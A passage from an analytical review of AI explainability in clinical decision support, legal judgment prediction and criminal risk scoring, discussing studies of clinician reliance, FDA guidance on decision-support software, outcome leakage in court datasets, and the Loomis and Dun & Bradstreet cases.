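An explanation can make clinicians less critical and still raise their average accuracy, provided the model is usually right. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis for 80 patients out of 100. Without explanations, doctors accept 70 per cent of its correct diagnoses and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the correct ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose also that doctors who reject a wrong diagnosis find the right one half the time, and that anyone who rejects a correct diagnosis is wrong. The number of correct decisions is then:

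- without explanations: 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 62
- with explanations: 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 76

Accuracy rises by 14 points even though the doctors now accept more of the model's mistakes. If the hospital later uses the model on patients for whom it is right only 20 times out of 100, doctors with the same habits will make 38 correct decisions without explanations and 34 with them. The hospital could foresee this drop from separate figures for right and wrong outputs, like those from Spitzer and colleagues, but not from average accuracy with the good model alone.

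*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which some of the advice was deliberately wrong. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, the review also lists this experiment among three associated with over-reliance or related biases, which arose particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. As in the invented example, an explanation can improve overall performance while making some errors harder to catch.

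*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while confusing ones could lower it. Gambetti and colleagues add that explanations often increased the mental effort of using the system.

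*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust increased in 24 of 33 assessments, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. These figures count favourable results without estimating how much explanations help, and they give small and large studies equal weight. The reviewers called the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

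The type of explanation seemed to matter. Heat maps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons did better with AI, but adding heat maps brought no significant further improvement. Several studies linked better opinions and better decisions to explanations that showed similar past cases or described the image in clinical concepts. Those formats are worth testing in larger trials, though the studies also differed in their tasks, models and participants.

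Some papers treat evidence that explanations increase clinicians' trust as evidence that they improve performance. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* says that explanations have been shown to improve clinical performance and the quality of decisions. Its example is a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians rated the AI as more useful and felt more confident when they saw which features had influenced a recommendation. Those ratings do not show that patients would have received better treatment.

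*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested whether doctors would believe any explanation they saw. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that the listed contributions belonged to the wrong features, without telling the doctors. This is a good way to test whether an explanation's content matters. But the researchers measured the benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the insulin dose with the doctor's confidence. Such a score can rise when doctors become more confident but no more accurate, so readers need the two results separately.

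### Clinicians faced with conflicting explanations

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they would do if two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same prediction. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included two cases from a system that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a deterioration alarm.

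For each case, participants saw the three factors that each of two methods ranked as most influential. In the first case, one method gave the most weight to the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the other did not include it. In the second case, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

Most participants were not very concerned. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation would prompt them to review the patient and that they would consider it along with everything else they knew. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said an alert would be worth taking seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". Three said different reasons could lead to the same clinical decision, but three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

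This attitude is sensible if the alert only sends someone to the bedside, because a nurse can examine a deteriorating patient without knowing why the software raised the alarm. The disagreement would be harder to ignore if the system recommended a drug based on a particular cause.

The researchers deliberately chose cases in which every prediction was correct. The interviews therefore cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a false alarm, or whether clinicians would pick the explanation they liked and act on it. Twelve participants said they trusted a system more when it matched their own thinking, which suggests that the second outcome is a real risk.

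Another criterion in the exercise was whether an explanation named the vital sign that later set off the alarm. A model that predicts an alarm hours ahead may rely on something else, such as the patient's age or length of stay. In that case, an explanation that leaves out the vital sign could be more faithful to the model, even though it looks less helpful to a nurse.

### The US exemption for reviewable software

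In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before a company can sell it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
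2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Criterion 4 gives developers a commercial reason to make a transparency claim, because a product that qualifies can avoid device regulation. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer does not have to show in a trial that clinicians review the basis of the software's recommendations or catch its errors.

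FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation and replaces guidance from 2022. The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency did not seek public comments first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is not legally binding, and developers can satisfy Criterion 4 in ways other than those it describes.

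For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for and who should use it, list its inputs and explain why they are relevant. Developers should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag anything missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software too.

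Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, however good its explanation is. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse when people have no time to consider other information. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their FDA webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the agency has moved urgency from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, as is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to warn of deterioration, a product much like the one in the Australian interviews.

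### Whether a heat map or feature ranking is enough

A chest X-ray classifier cannot qualify for the exemption because it analyses medical images and so fails Criterion 1. It remains a device even if it displays a heat map or any other explanation beside its prediction.

A feature ranking is a harder case because it can accompany a model that uses ordinary medical records. The FDA gives a close example. A program reads a patient's record, including the findings of the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the use is not urgent. The agency still considers it a device, for three reasons:

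- Clinicians cannot tell exactly which information from the record and the radiologist's report the program considers.
- They do not get enough detail about the training and validation data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.
- They cannot see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

A SHAP ranking might fix the last fault, but not the other two. The FDA's example of software that passes suggests follow-up options for COPD patients based on their age and daily steps. It explains in plain language how it uses these inputs, compares the patient with similar people in its database, and warns about days with missing data.

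Under the guidance, a ranking is therefore neither required nor sufficient by itself. This approach makes sense when the software applies a published guideline, because a doctor can read the guideline and check whether the patient meets its conditions. With a machine learning score, the doctor may see that kidney function added eight points but have no independent way to tell whether eight is correct.

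Lawyers who advise developers see some uncertainty in the FDA's guidance. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more a product is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will treat it as a device. Another firm, Covington, treats the status of proprietary algorithms as an open question in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance mentions machine learning as one possible approach, so using it does not disqualify a product. But the FDA does not say how much of the calculation a clinician must be able to follow.

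Developers could follow all of the recommendations without testing whether the reasons on the screen are faithful to the model. The program in the Ward 4 example could print "poor kidney function and two earlier admissions", which would look like relevant information about the patient. The recommendation to list inputs might help more, because a careful doctor might question the use of the ward number if the developer had to list it and explain its relevance.

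The FDA also says that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets Criterion 4. It does not specify a test with wrong recommendations, although such a test is needed to show whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice well enough to reject it. According to MDedge, Jabbour and colleagues noted that regulatory guidance had presented explanations as a possible protection against biased models before anyone had established that they worked.

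### What public device summaries can show

The FDA publishes information about software it has authorised as a medical device, so outsiders can look for evidence of testing. Fotopoulos cites a systematic review of more than 900 AI devices, 717 of them for radiology. Of the radiology devices, only 33 had documented prospective testing, in which researchers plan a study and then collect new cases, and only 56 had documented testing with a human in the loop.

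These figures are about the devices as a whole and do not show how many developers tested an explanation. But a study of how a heat map affects radiologists has to include radiologists, so at most 56 of the 717 devices, or 8 per cent, could have had such a study in the documents reviewed. The real number could be much lower, because a study that includes radiologists may test only the product as a whole.

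Developers may have run tests they did not publish, but without a description of those tests, a hospital cannot treat FDA authorisation as evidence that a device's explanations are faithful or useful. A heat map in a product summary shows only that the product displays one. The EU's AI Act adds transparency duties for high-risk systems, but a duty to make outputs understandable is not evidence that clinicians understand them.

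### Explanations in clinical use

The evidence that explanations can mislead clinicians comes mainly from experiments, such as the study with biased heat maps. In these experiments, researchers knew the right diagnosis and could compare clinicians who saw an explanation with clinicians who did not. In ordinary care, nobody knows what a doctor would have decided without the explanation, and investigators may not know what the doctor saw unless the system stored it.

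There has also been little opportunity to observe harm or benefit in some fields. Fotopoulos reviewed 371 cancer imaging studies, of which only 45 reported integrating a model into a decision-support system, and few of those systems reached clinical use. A lack of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The best-known successes come from researchers who examined models for hidden faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of variables in patients' records. Closer inspection showed that one of the strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Priests often visit people who are dying, so the association was real, but the predictions could go wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used heat maps and other methods to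 show that models for detecting the disease on chest X-rays relied on misleading cues.

In these cases, specialists had time to study the model and were looking for faults. A doctor on a ward is often in a hurry, sees the model's explanation for one patient at a time, and may have no reason to suspect a fault.

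## Explanations in research on predicting court decisions

Researchers have built models that predict the result of a legal case from a text about it, for example whether a worker will win a claim for unfair dismissal or whether a state has violated someone's human rights. These predictions could help people decide whether to sue, settle or appeal, but only if the model uses information available before the court decides. Researchers can rarely obtain claim forms, defences and case files, so most studies use published judgments, which courts write once they know the outcome.

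### Predicting a decision from its own text

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) distinguish forecasting, in which the model reads only texts from before the decision, from two easier tasks. In outcome identification, the model has to find the verdict in the text. In outcome classification, researchers remove the verdict, but the court wrote the remaining text knowing what it was. According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 review of the field by Medvedeva and McBride argued that relatively few studies strictly predict future judgments. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) makes the same criticism. When the input includes the verdict, a high score is no evidence that the model would be useful in practice.

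A decision's text can still reveal the outcome after the verdict is removed, because a judge who has rejected a claim tends to write that the claimant "failed to establish" something. Watson and colleagues measured how much such phrases help models predict outcomes. They took 33,158 claims from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal and trained models to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. The models read a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) long on average. A language model wrote the summaries and was instructed to leave out the outcome, but legal experts still found language that revealed it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

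The best model that people could read directly gave a weight to each three-word phrase. The researchers had the language model DeepSeek review all 5,000 phrases, and it marked 200 as giving away the outcome. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance across the three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model or people | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, giveaways removed from the test texts | 60.9 |
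| Model retrained without the giveaways | 61.6 |
| Model with only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students with the same texts | about 51 |

A model given only the giveaways beat the law students. Yet the model retrained without them did almost as well as the original, and Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can keep using judgments if they audit them for leaks. That may be too optimistic. In a check on 30 phrases, DeepSeek agreed with a law professor on only 53 per cent and with a PhD candidate on 67 per cent. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", begins the name of a common wage claim, which a worker could write on the claim form. DeepSeek may also have missed real giveaways, which the retrained model could still use. Even after the deletions, a judgment contains only the facts the court chose to mention.

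A more direct test uses documents from before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, and performance fell. Watson and colleagues point out that some of the fall may instead be because early documents can lack information that later decided the case.

### What an explanation of such a model describes

In the tribunal model, the phrase "claimant failed to" counted heavily towards a loss. This explanation is faithful to the model because the phrase's weight is part of the calculation. But the phrase reflects how judges write up lost claims and doesn't explain why claimants lose, so it wouldn't help a lawyer prepare a claim. It was useful to the researchers because it showed that the outcome had leaked into the model's input text.

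Models that predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights have used a standard opening sentence as a clue to the outcome. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies a data set of about 11,000 cases, in which a model reads the facts section of a judgment and predicts whether the court found a violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining the complaint. The data set labels them "no violation". Nearly all of them begin with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In other cases, that information is in an earlier section that the data set leaves out.

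The word "represented" was therefore a strong clue to the label, as were the paragraph numbers, which are lower when no other section comes first. If an explanation method highlighted "represented", a reader might think that having a lawyer influences the judges, when the word only indicates which template the court used. The facts themselves are not neutral either, because court staff draft them during the proceedings and finalise them only once the outcome is settled.

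### Highlighted passages and experts' choices

Many legal papers explain a prediction by highlighting parts of the text, and researchers usually judge the highlights by comparing them with passages a lawyer has marked. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) built a data set for this from 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases. A lawyer with experience of the court marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. For the rest, the researchers used the paragraphs the judges referred to. Their models predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claimed the state had violated, not the court's decision, which depends much more on earlier case law.

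The model in this study scores each paragraph from 0 to 1, drops those that score 0.5 or less, and bases its prediction on the rest. Two layers of the network mix information between paragraphs before this selection, so a selected paragraph can carry information from a dropped one without the reader seeing where it came from. The selection therefore does not guarantee faithfulness, even though it appears to prevent dropped paragraphs from influencing the prediction.

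Agreement with the lawyer measures plausibility, and lawyers disagree with each other. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two experts marked the passages that mattered in 40 cases from the same court, covering 76 combinations of a case and an allegation. One expert marked an average of 485 words per combination and the other 373. The paper presents a taxonomy of the reasons they disagreed. A model can therefore score lower for highlighting a passage that a different lawyer would have chosen.

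T.Y.S.S and colleagues made better use of the comparison between highlights and experts' passages. An expert on the court identified the legally irrelevant words among those that best predicted the outcome, and the researchers trained the model to ignore them. Afterwards, the highlights consistently matched the experts' passages better. Since the explanation method stayed the same, the improvement suggests that the model itself had changed, but it does not show that any particular highlight is faithful.

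It is also unclear whether lawyers want highlights. T.Y.S.S and colleagues mention a small 2021 study by Branting and colleagues in which users did not find a prediction model's highlights useful for making their own predictions.

### Precedents as explanations

Lawyers argue from earlier cases, known as precedents, more than from individual words. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024), an explanation therefore consists of the training cases that most affected a prediction. The obvious way to find them is to remove one case, retrain the model and see what changes, but with more than 8,000 training cases this would take far too long. Valvoda and Cotterell used influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on a new case z′ would change if a training case z counted slightly more:

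influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the error on one case, and ∇ℓ lists how that error responds to each of the model's parameters. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. If adjusting the model to fit z also makes it fit z′ better, the influence is negative, because the error on z′ falls.

Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with the human rights court's own use of precedent. They called a precedent "applied" if the new case had the same outcome and "distinguished" if it had the opposite one. When they included every earlier case in which applicants had relied on the same articles, the highest correlation was 0.18, for applied precedents in which the court had found a violation. When they included only precedents that the judges cited, no correlation was above 0.013.

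The second figure looks worse than it is because the data contain only 2,012 cited precedents of this kind, compared with 643,377 under the broader definition, and a rank correlation with something so rare has to be low even if the ranking is perfect. The results for distinguished precedents are more informative because they stayed close to zero under both definitions. To distinguish a precedent, a judge has to explain why two similar cases differ, and the models showed little sign of doing anything comparable.

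The more accurate models did not match the judges more closely. The most accurate one had an F1 score of 0.68 and an overall correlation of 0.085, while the least accurate had 0.64 and 0.137. The explanations can still be good despite the poor match, because if the influence estimates are right, they show that the model does not use precedent as a judge would. To check the estimates, researchers could remove the top-ranked cases, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes.

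### Written reasons for Indian judgments

In several projects on Indian courts, researchers ask a language model for a prediction and a written reason. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024), Nigam, Deroy and colleagues tried to recreate the position of a judge before the decision. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only selected parts of Supreme Court judgments. The selections ranged from the facts alone to the facts with statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings and arguments. The facts were still the court's version, since they came from the finished judgment.

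Three legal experts rated 25 of the explanations from 1 to 5 on clarity (how easy the reasoning is to follow) and linking (how well it supports the outcome). With the facts alone, the averages were 3.13 for clarity and 3.66 for linking. With all the material and an instruction to think step by step, they rose to 3.73 and 4.27.

*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) also limits the input to the facts. Several of its prompts ask for the outcome first and then for the key sentences that justify it, so the written reason cannot have influenced the answer.

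### Vichara and its three ratings

Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, reused clarity and linking and added a third measure, usefulness. Their system, also called Vichara, handles Indian appeals in six steps:

1. A classifier labels each sentence by its role, such as facts, argument or ruling by the present court.
2. A language model uses the facts to summarise who is appealing and what they want.
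3. It extracts "decision points", which record each legal issue, who decided it, how and why.
4. It summarises the present court's ruling from that court's decision points and the last sentence labelled as its ruling.
5. It compares the summary with what the appellant wanted and predicts "granted" or "dismissed".
6. It receives the predicted outcome with the earlier material and writes an explanation under five headings, from the facts to the "Predicted Conclusion".

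The prompt for step 5 asks whether the court "fully or partially granted what the appellant was seeking", which is a decision the court has already made. In the paper's own example, the Indian state of Maharashtra wants to tax a sale of standing timber. The document ends with the court's conclusion that the timber counted as goods and the transaction was a sale of goods. Vichara then writes that the court "is expected to rule" that the sale is taxable.

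Nair and Anish present the system as a response to India's backlog of more than 51 million pending cases. Step 4 summarises the ruling, but a pending appeal does not have one yet, so the reported scores do not show how the system would perform on the backlog.

Three practising advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. They saw each explanation with the case document and the predicted outcome. The last column shows how well each model predicted outcomes on PredEx, the larger of the two test sets.

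| Language model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | Prediction (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 72.1 |

None of the three measures assesses faithfulness. Clarity concerns the writing. Linking concerns how the stated reasons connect to the predicted outcome. But the language model already had that outcome when it wrote the reasons, so it only had to argue for it, which a skilled advocate can do for either side.

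Usefulness comes closest, but the paper defines it in two ways. The main text defines it as how far the explanation helps a lawyer understand the court's reasoning, while the instructions to the advocates define it as how far the explanation helps a reader understand "the reasoning behind the AI's decision". The advocates could check the court's reasoning against the document but had nothing to check the AI's reasoning against, so even a perfect score for usefulness would only show that they found the explanation convincing.

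The advocates' ratings do not match the models' accuracy either. Mistral-7B came second on all three measures, although it was the worst of the four models at predicting outcomes on both test sets. The advocates agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), which makes the ratings a more reliable record of what advocates like.

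On 25 cases, GPT-4o mini wrote clear, well-organised accounts of judgments, and three advocates preferred them to the accounts from three smaller models. This is a worthwhile result for a tool that summarises decided cases, but it does not support the paper's statement that lawyers can use the explanations to "trace reasoning from evidence to outcome", if that means the system's own reasoning.

Researchers could test the linking score by giving step 6 the wrong outcome for some of the cases and asking advocates to rate the explanations without telling them that some outcomes are wrong. If the explanations for the wrong outcomes scored nearly as well as the others, the linking score would mainly reflect the language model's skill at advocacy.

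Nair and Anish ran one test that bears on faithfulness, removing the steps one at a time and measuring the effect on 56 cases. Without the decision points, accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent, or by about five cases. The decision points seem to matter to the predictions in general, though the test does not show which of them mattered in a given case. The summary from step 4 would be a more faithful explanation of a single prediction, because step 5 takes it as input. In the timber case, the summary amounts to "the court has said that the sale is taxable", which would also have shown the reader that the system was not forecasting.

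### Measuring faithfulness on human rights cases

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested explanations on the model itself. They trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, on 9,000 human rights cases to predict violations of ten articles. They call these alleged violations, but according to T.Y.S.S and colleagues, the version of the data they used records the violations the court found.

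The researchers tested whether trying to make the model fairer would also change its explanations. They added a training penalty that pushes the model to represent pairs such as "honest" and "deceptive" as opposites, intended to weaken stereotypes. They trained the model with and without the penalty, five times each, using different random settings. For 200 test cases, they ranked the tokens with SHAP and with Integrated Gradients, then ran the sufficiency test by masking all but the top tokens. The score is the resulting change in the predicted probability, so lower is better.

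| Tokens kept | SHAP, original | SHAP, with penalty | Integrated Gradients, original | Integrated Gradients, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

With the penalty, the SHAP explanations became less faithful in all five runs and at all three thresholds. Accuracy hardly changed (macro-F1 went from 0.670 to 0.656, within the normal variation between runs). Fairness did not improve either. The average gap in predicted violations between cases that mentioned an ethnic or minority group and other cases went from 0.119 to 0.117. When the researchers paired the words at random, the explanations got worse by a similar amount, so the cause was this type of penalty, not stereotypes.

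The same method can therefore explain one model less faithfully than another that is equally accurate and fair. If developers retrain a model after a legal paper has validated its explanations, they need to repeat the test. The effect may not occur in all models, since it appeared in only four of six runs with two other language models. Comprehensiveness, the companion test that removes the top tokens, showed no clear change.

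The absolute numbers are harder to interpret than the differences. For the original model, keeping about 50 tokens was hardly better than keeping five, which is odd if SHAP ranked the tokens well. Most cases involve violations of only one or two of the ten articles, so many of the probabilities may be low whichever tokens remain, which would make the average change small. A score for randomly chosen tokens would show whether 0.128 is good. El Kacemi and colleagues also warn that masking produces unnatural inputs.

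Expert ratings cannot replace such tests, as the study's handling of long cases shows. LegalBERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, and about 80 per cent of the cases are longer, so the researchers gave it only the first 256 and last 256 tokens of those cases. Any explanation that cited a fact found only in the middle of a long case would be false, even if a lawyer found it sensible. However, the study involved no lawyers, and a list of tokens may be of no use to them even if it is faithful.

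### Whether a legal reason has to be faithful

Lawyers could object that faithfulness is the wrong standard for legal explanations. A judge's written opinion sets out the facts and law that justify the decision, rather than recording the judge's thoughts, and an appeal court examines whether they do justify it. By the same logic, a generated rationale would be good if it made a sound legal argument, even if it didn't describe how the model reached its prediction. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour explanations in the form of arguments for a related reason. Legal conclusions depend on values and can give way to a better counterargument, so people need an explanation they can contest.

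This objection is convincing when a lawyer wants the argument and does not rely on the prediction, for example when summarising a decided case, drafting submissions for one side or finding points that the other side might raise. The lawyer can check the argument without knowing how the software produced it, and takes responsibility for using it. Even then, the argument has to be more than plausible. Its facts have to be in the record, and its precedents have to exist and still be good law. Ratings for clarity and linking do not measure whether an argument meets these requirements.

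The objection fails when someone relies on the prediction. A dismissed worker might turn down a settlement because a model gives them an 80 per cent chance of winning. A sound argument that the dismissal was unfair is a reason why the worker ought to win, but it does not show that the 80 per cent is reliable. If the model learned from phrases such as "claimant failed to", which no claim form contains, the estimate may be worthless even though the argument is correct.

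A language model's written explanation of a prediction also fails when the purpose is to find bias. T.Y.S.S and colleagues found that their models used information related to nationality, which has no legal bearing on whether a state violated someone's rights. A language model could write a respectable legal argument for a prediction that depended on which country the applicant was suing, and anyone who checked only the argument would miss the bias.

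The comparison with judges is also weak because a generated rationale does not bind the model in later cases, whereas courts expect a judge who gives a reason to follow it in the next similar case. In common-law systems, that reason can also bind other courts. Finding out whether the model would treat the next case the same way requires a faithfulness test, in which researchers change the facts named in the rationale and see whether the prediction changes.

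Some systems avoid the conflict because the argument produces the outcome. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe how to write a precedent as three rules: one that favours the claimant, one that favours the defendant, and one that decides which of them prevails. If a program reaches its result by applying these rules, the reason it prints is both the justification for the result and its cause. The drawback is that somebody has to turn the cases into formal rules, which Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge is a complex task.

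## Explanations in courts and in the law on automated decisions

American courts use COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The legal dispute over COMPAS began because its developer, Northpointe (which trades as equivant), keeps the formula secret, not because the company gave a false explanation.

### What Eric Loomis could see

The state of Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. Its three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, showed a high risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk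 assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in confinement.

Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that nobody can check the accuracy of a secret calculation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answer or argued that other facts made the scores inaccurate.

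This protected Loomis against errors in the inputs but not in the calculation. He could not see how much the 12 arrests had added to his score or which population the program had compared him with. An expert witness testified that the judge did not know either, not even whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The justices did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge also has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. In Loomis's case, the trial judge had said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Any report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and warn the judge that:

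- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS labels too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
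- Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These are good reasons for caution, but a judge cannot tell from them how far to discount a score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, point out that a judge who doesn't know how many points a defendant got for age or criminal record cannot work out how much weight to give anything else, such as a new drug treatment programme. The judge might also count the record twice, once directly and once through the score.

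The ruling did not require Northpointe to explain the scores, so it set no standard for a faithful explanation. To describe in general how COMPAS works, the justices cited the company's own guide, which says that the scores depend largely on criminal history. Neither Loomis nor the justices had the formula, so they could not check that claim. Northpointe has since said that every agency using its tools has full access to their variables and logic, but as Rudin and colleagues note, the person being scored does not.

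### An approximation presented as the real model

When a company keeps its model secret, outsiders may try to reconstruct it from its outputs. ProPublica, a news organisation, tried this in 2016 with COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It reported that the program was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as higher risk. Anyone can test that claim without COMPAS's formula by comparing the scores with what the defendants later did. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published rejoinder, disputes ProPublica's statistics. ProPublica also fitted its own formula to the scores. Race still mattered in that formula after allowing for age, sex and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS scores depended on race in the same way.

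ProPublica's formula does not show that COMPAS uses race. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an approximation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different inputs. If age and criminal record are correlated with race, a formula that uses race can imitate a program that never receives it. ProPublica's formula was a post hoc explanation, and there was no evidence that it was faithful to COMPAS.

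Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found a reason to doubt Northpointe's guide, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three other scales. In a weighted sum, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. If the guide is right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, will lie on a straight line. In the Broward data they lay on a curve. The researchers estimated that an extra year lowered the raw violence score by about 0.205 before the age of 22 but only 0.025 after 48.

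An invented example shows how a curve of this kind can make race appear to matter. Suppose a program gives 10 points to people aged 20, 4 points to those aged 30 and 2 points to those aged 40, and uses nothing else. With equal numbers of people at each age, the best straight line gives 9.3, 5.3 and 1.3 points, which is too low at 20 and 40 and too high at 30. If most of the 30-year-olds are white, an analyst who adds race to the formula will get a closer fit by subtracting points for white people, even though the program has no information about race.

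After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, a weaker claim than that it does not. They had none of the answers used to calculate the scales for work, education and drug use, and they say that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. Their reconstruction is also an approximation, but they present it as one.

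Northpointe replied that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and that changes made to the variables were beyond its scope. In their 2020 response, Rudin and colleagues asked how an equation could be informal. They have the better argument, since a reader of a published equation has no reason to expect missing steps. But the company was right to object, in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, to a different research team's statement that COMPAS predicts risk from 137 inputs, because most of those inputs are used to assess an offender's needs. Rudin and colleagues had also described COMPAS as based on 137 variables, and they later acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26. Either side could have settled these questions quickly with the formula in hand.

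### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, people have a right to more information than Loomis got, at least when software alone makes a decision with serious effects on them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained this phrase in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

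An Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But the score indicated very good credit. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was "contrary to the facts", since the profile actually used had led to her rejection.

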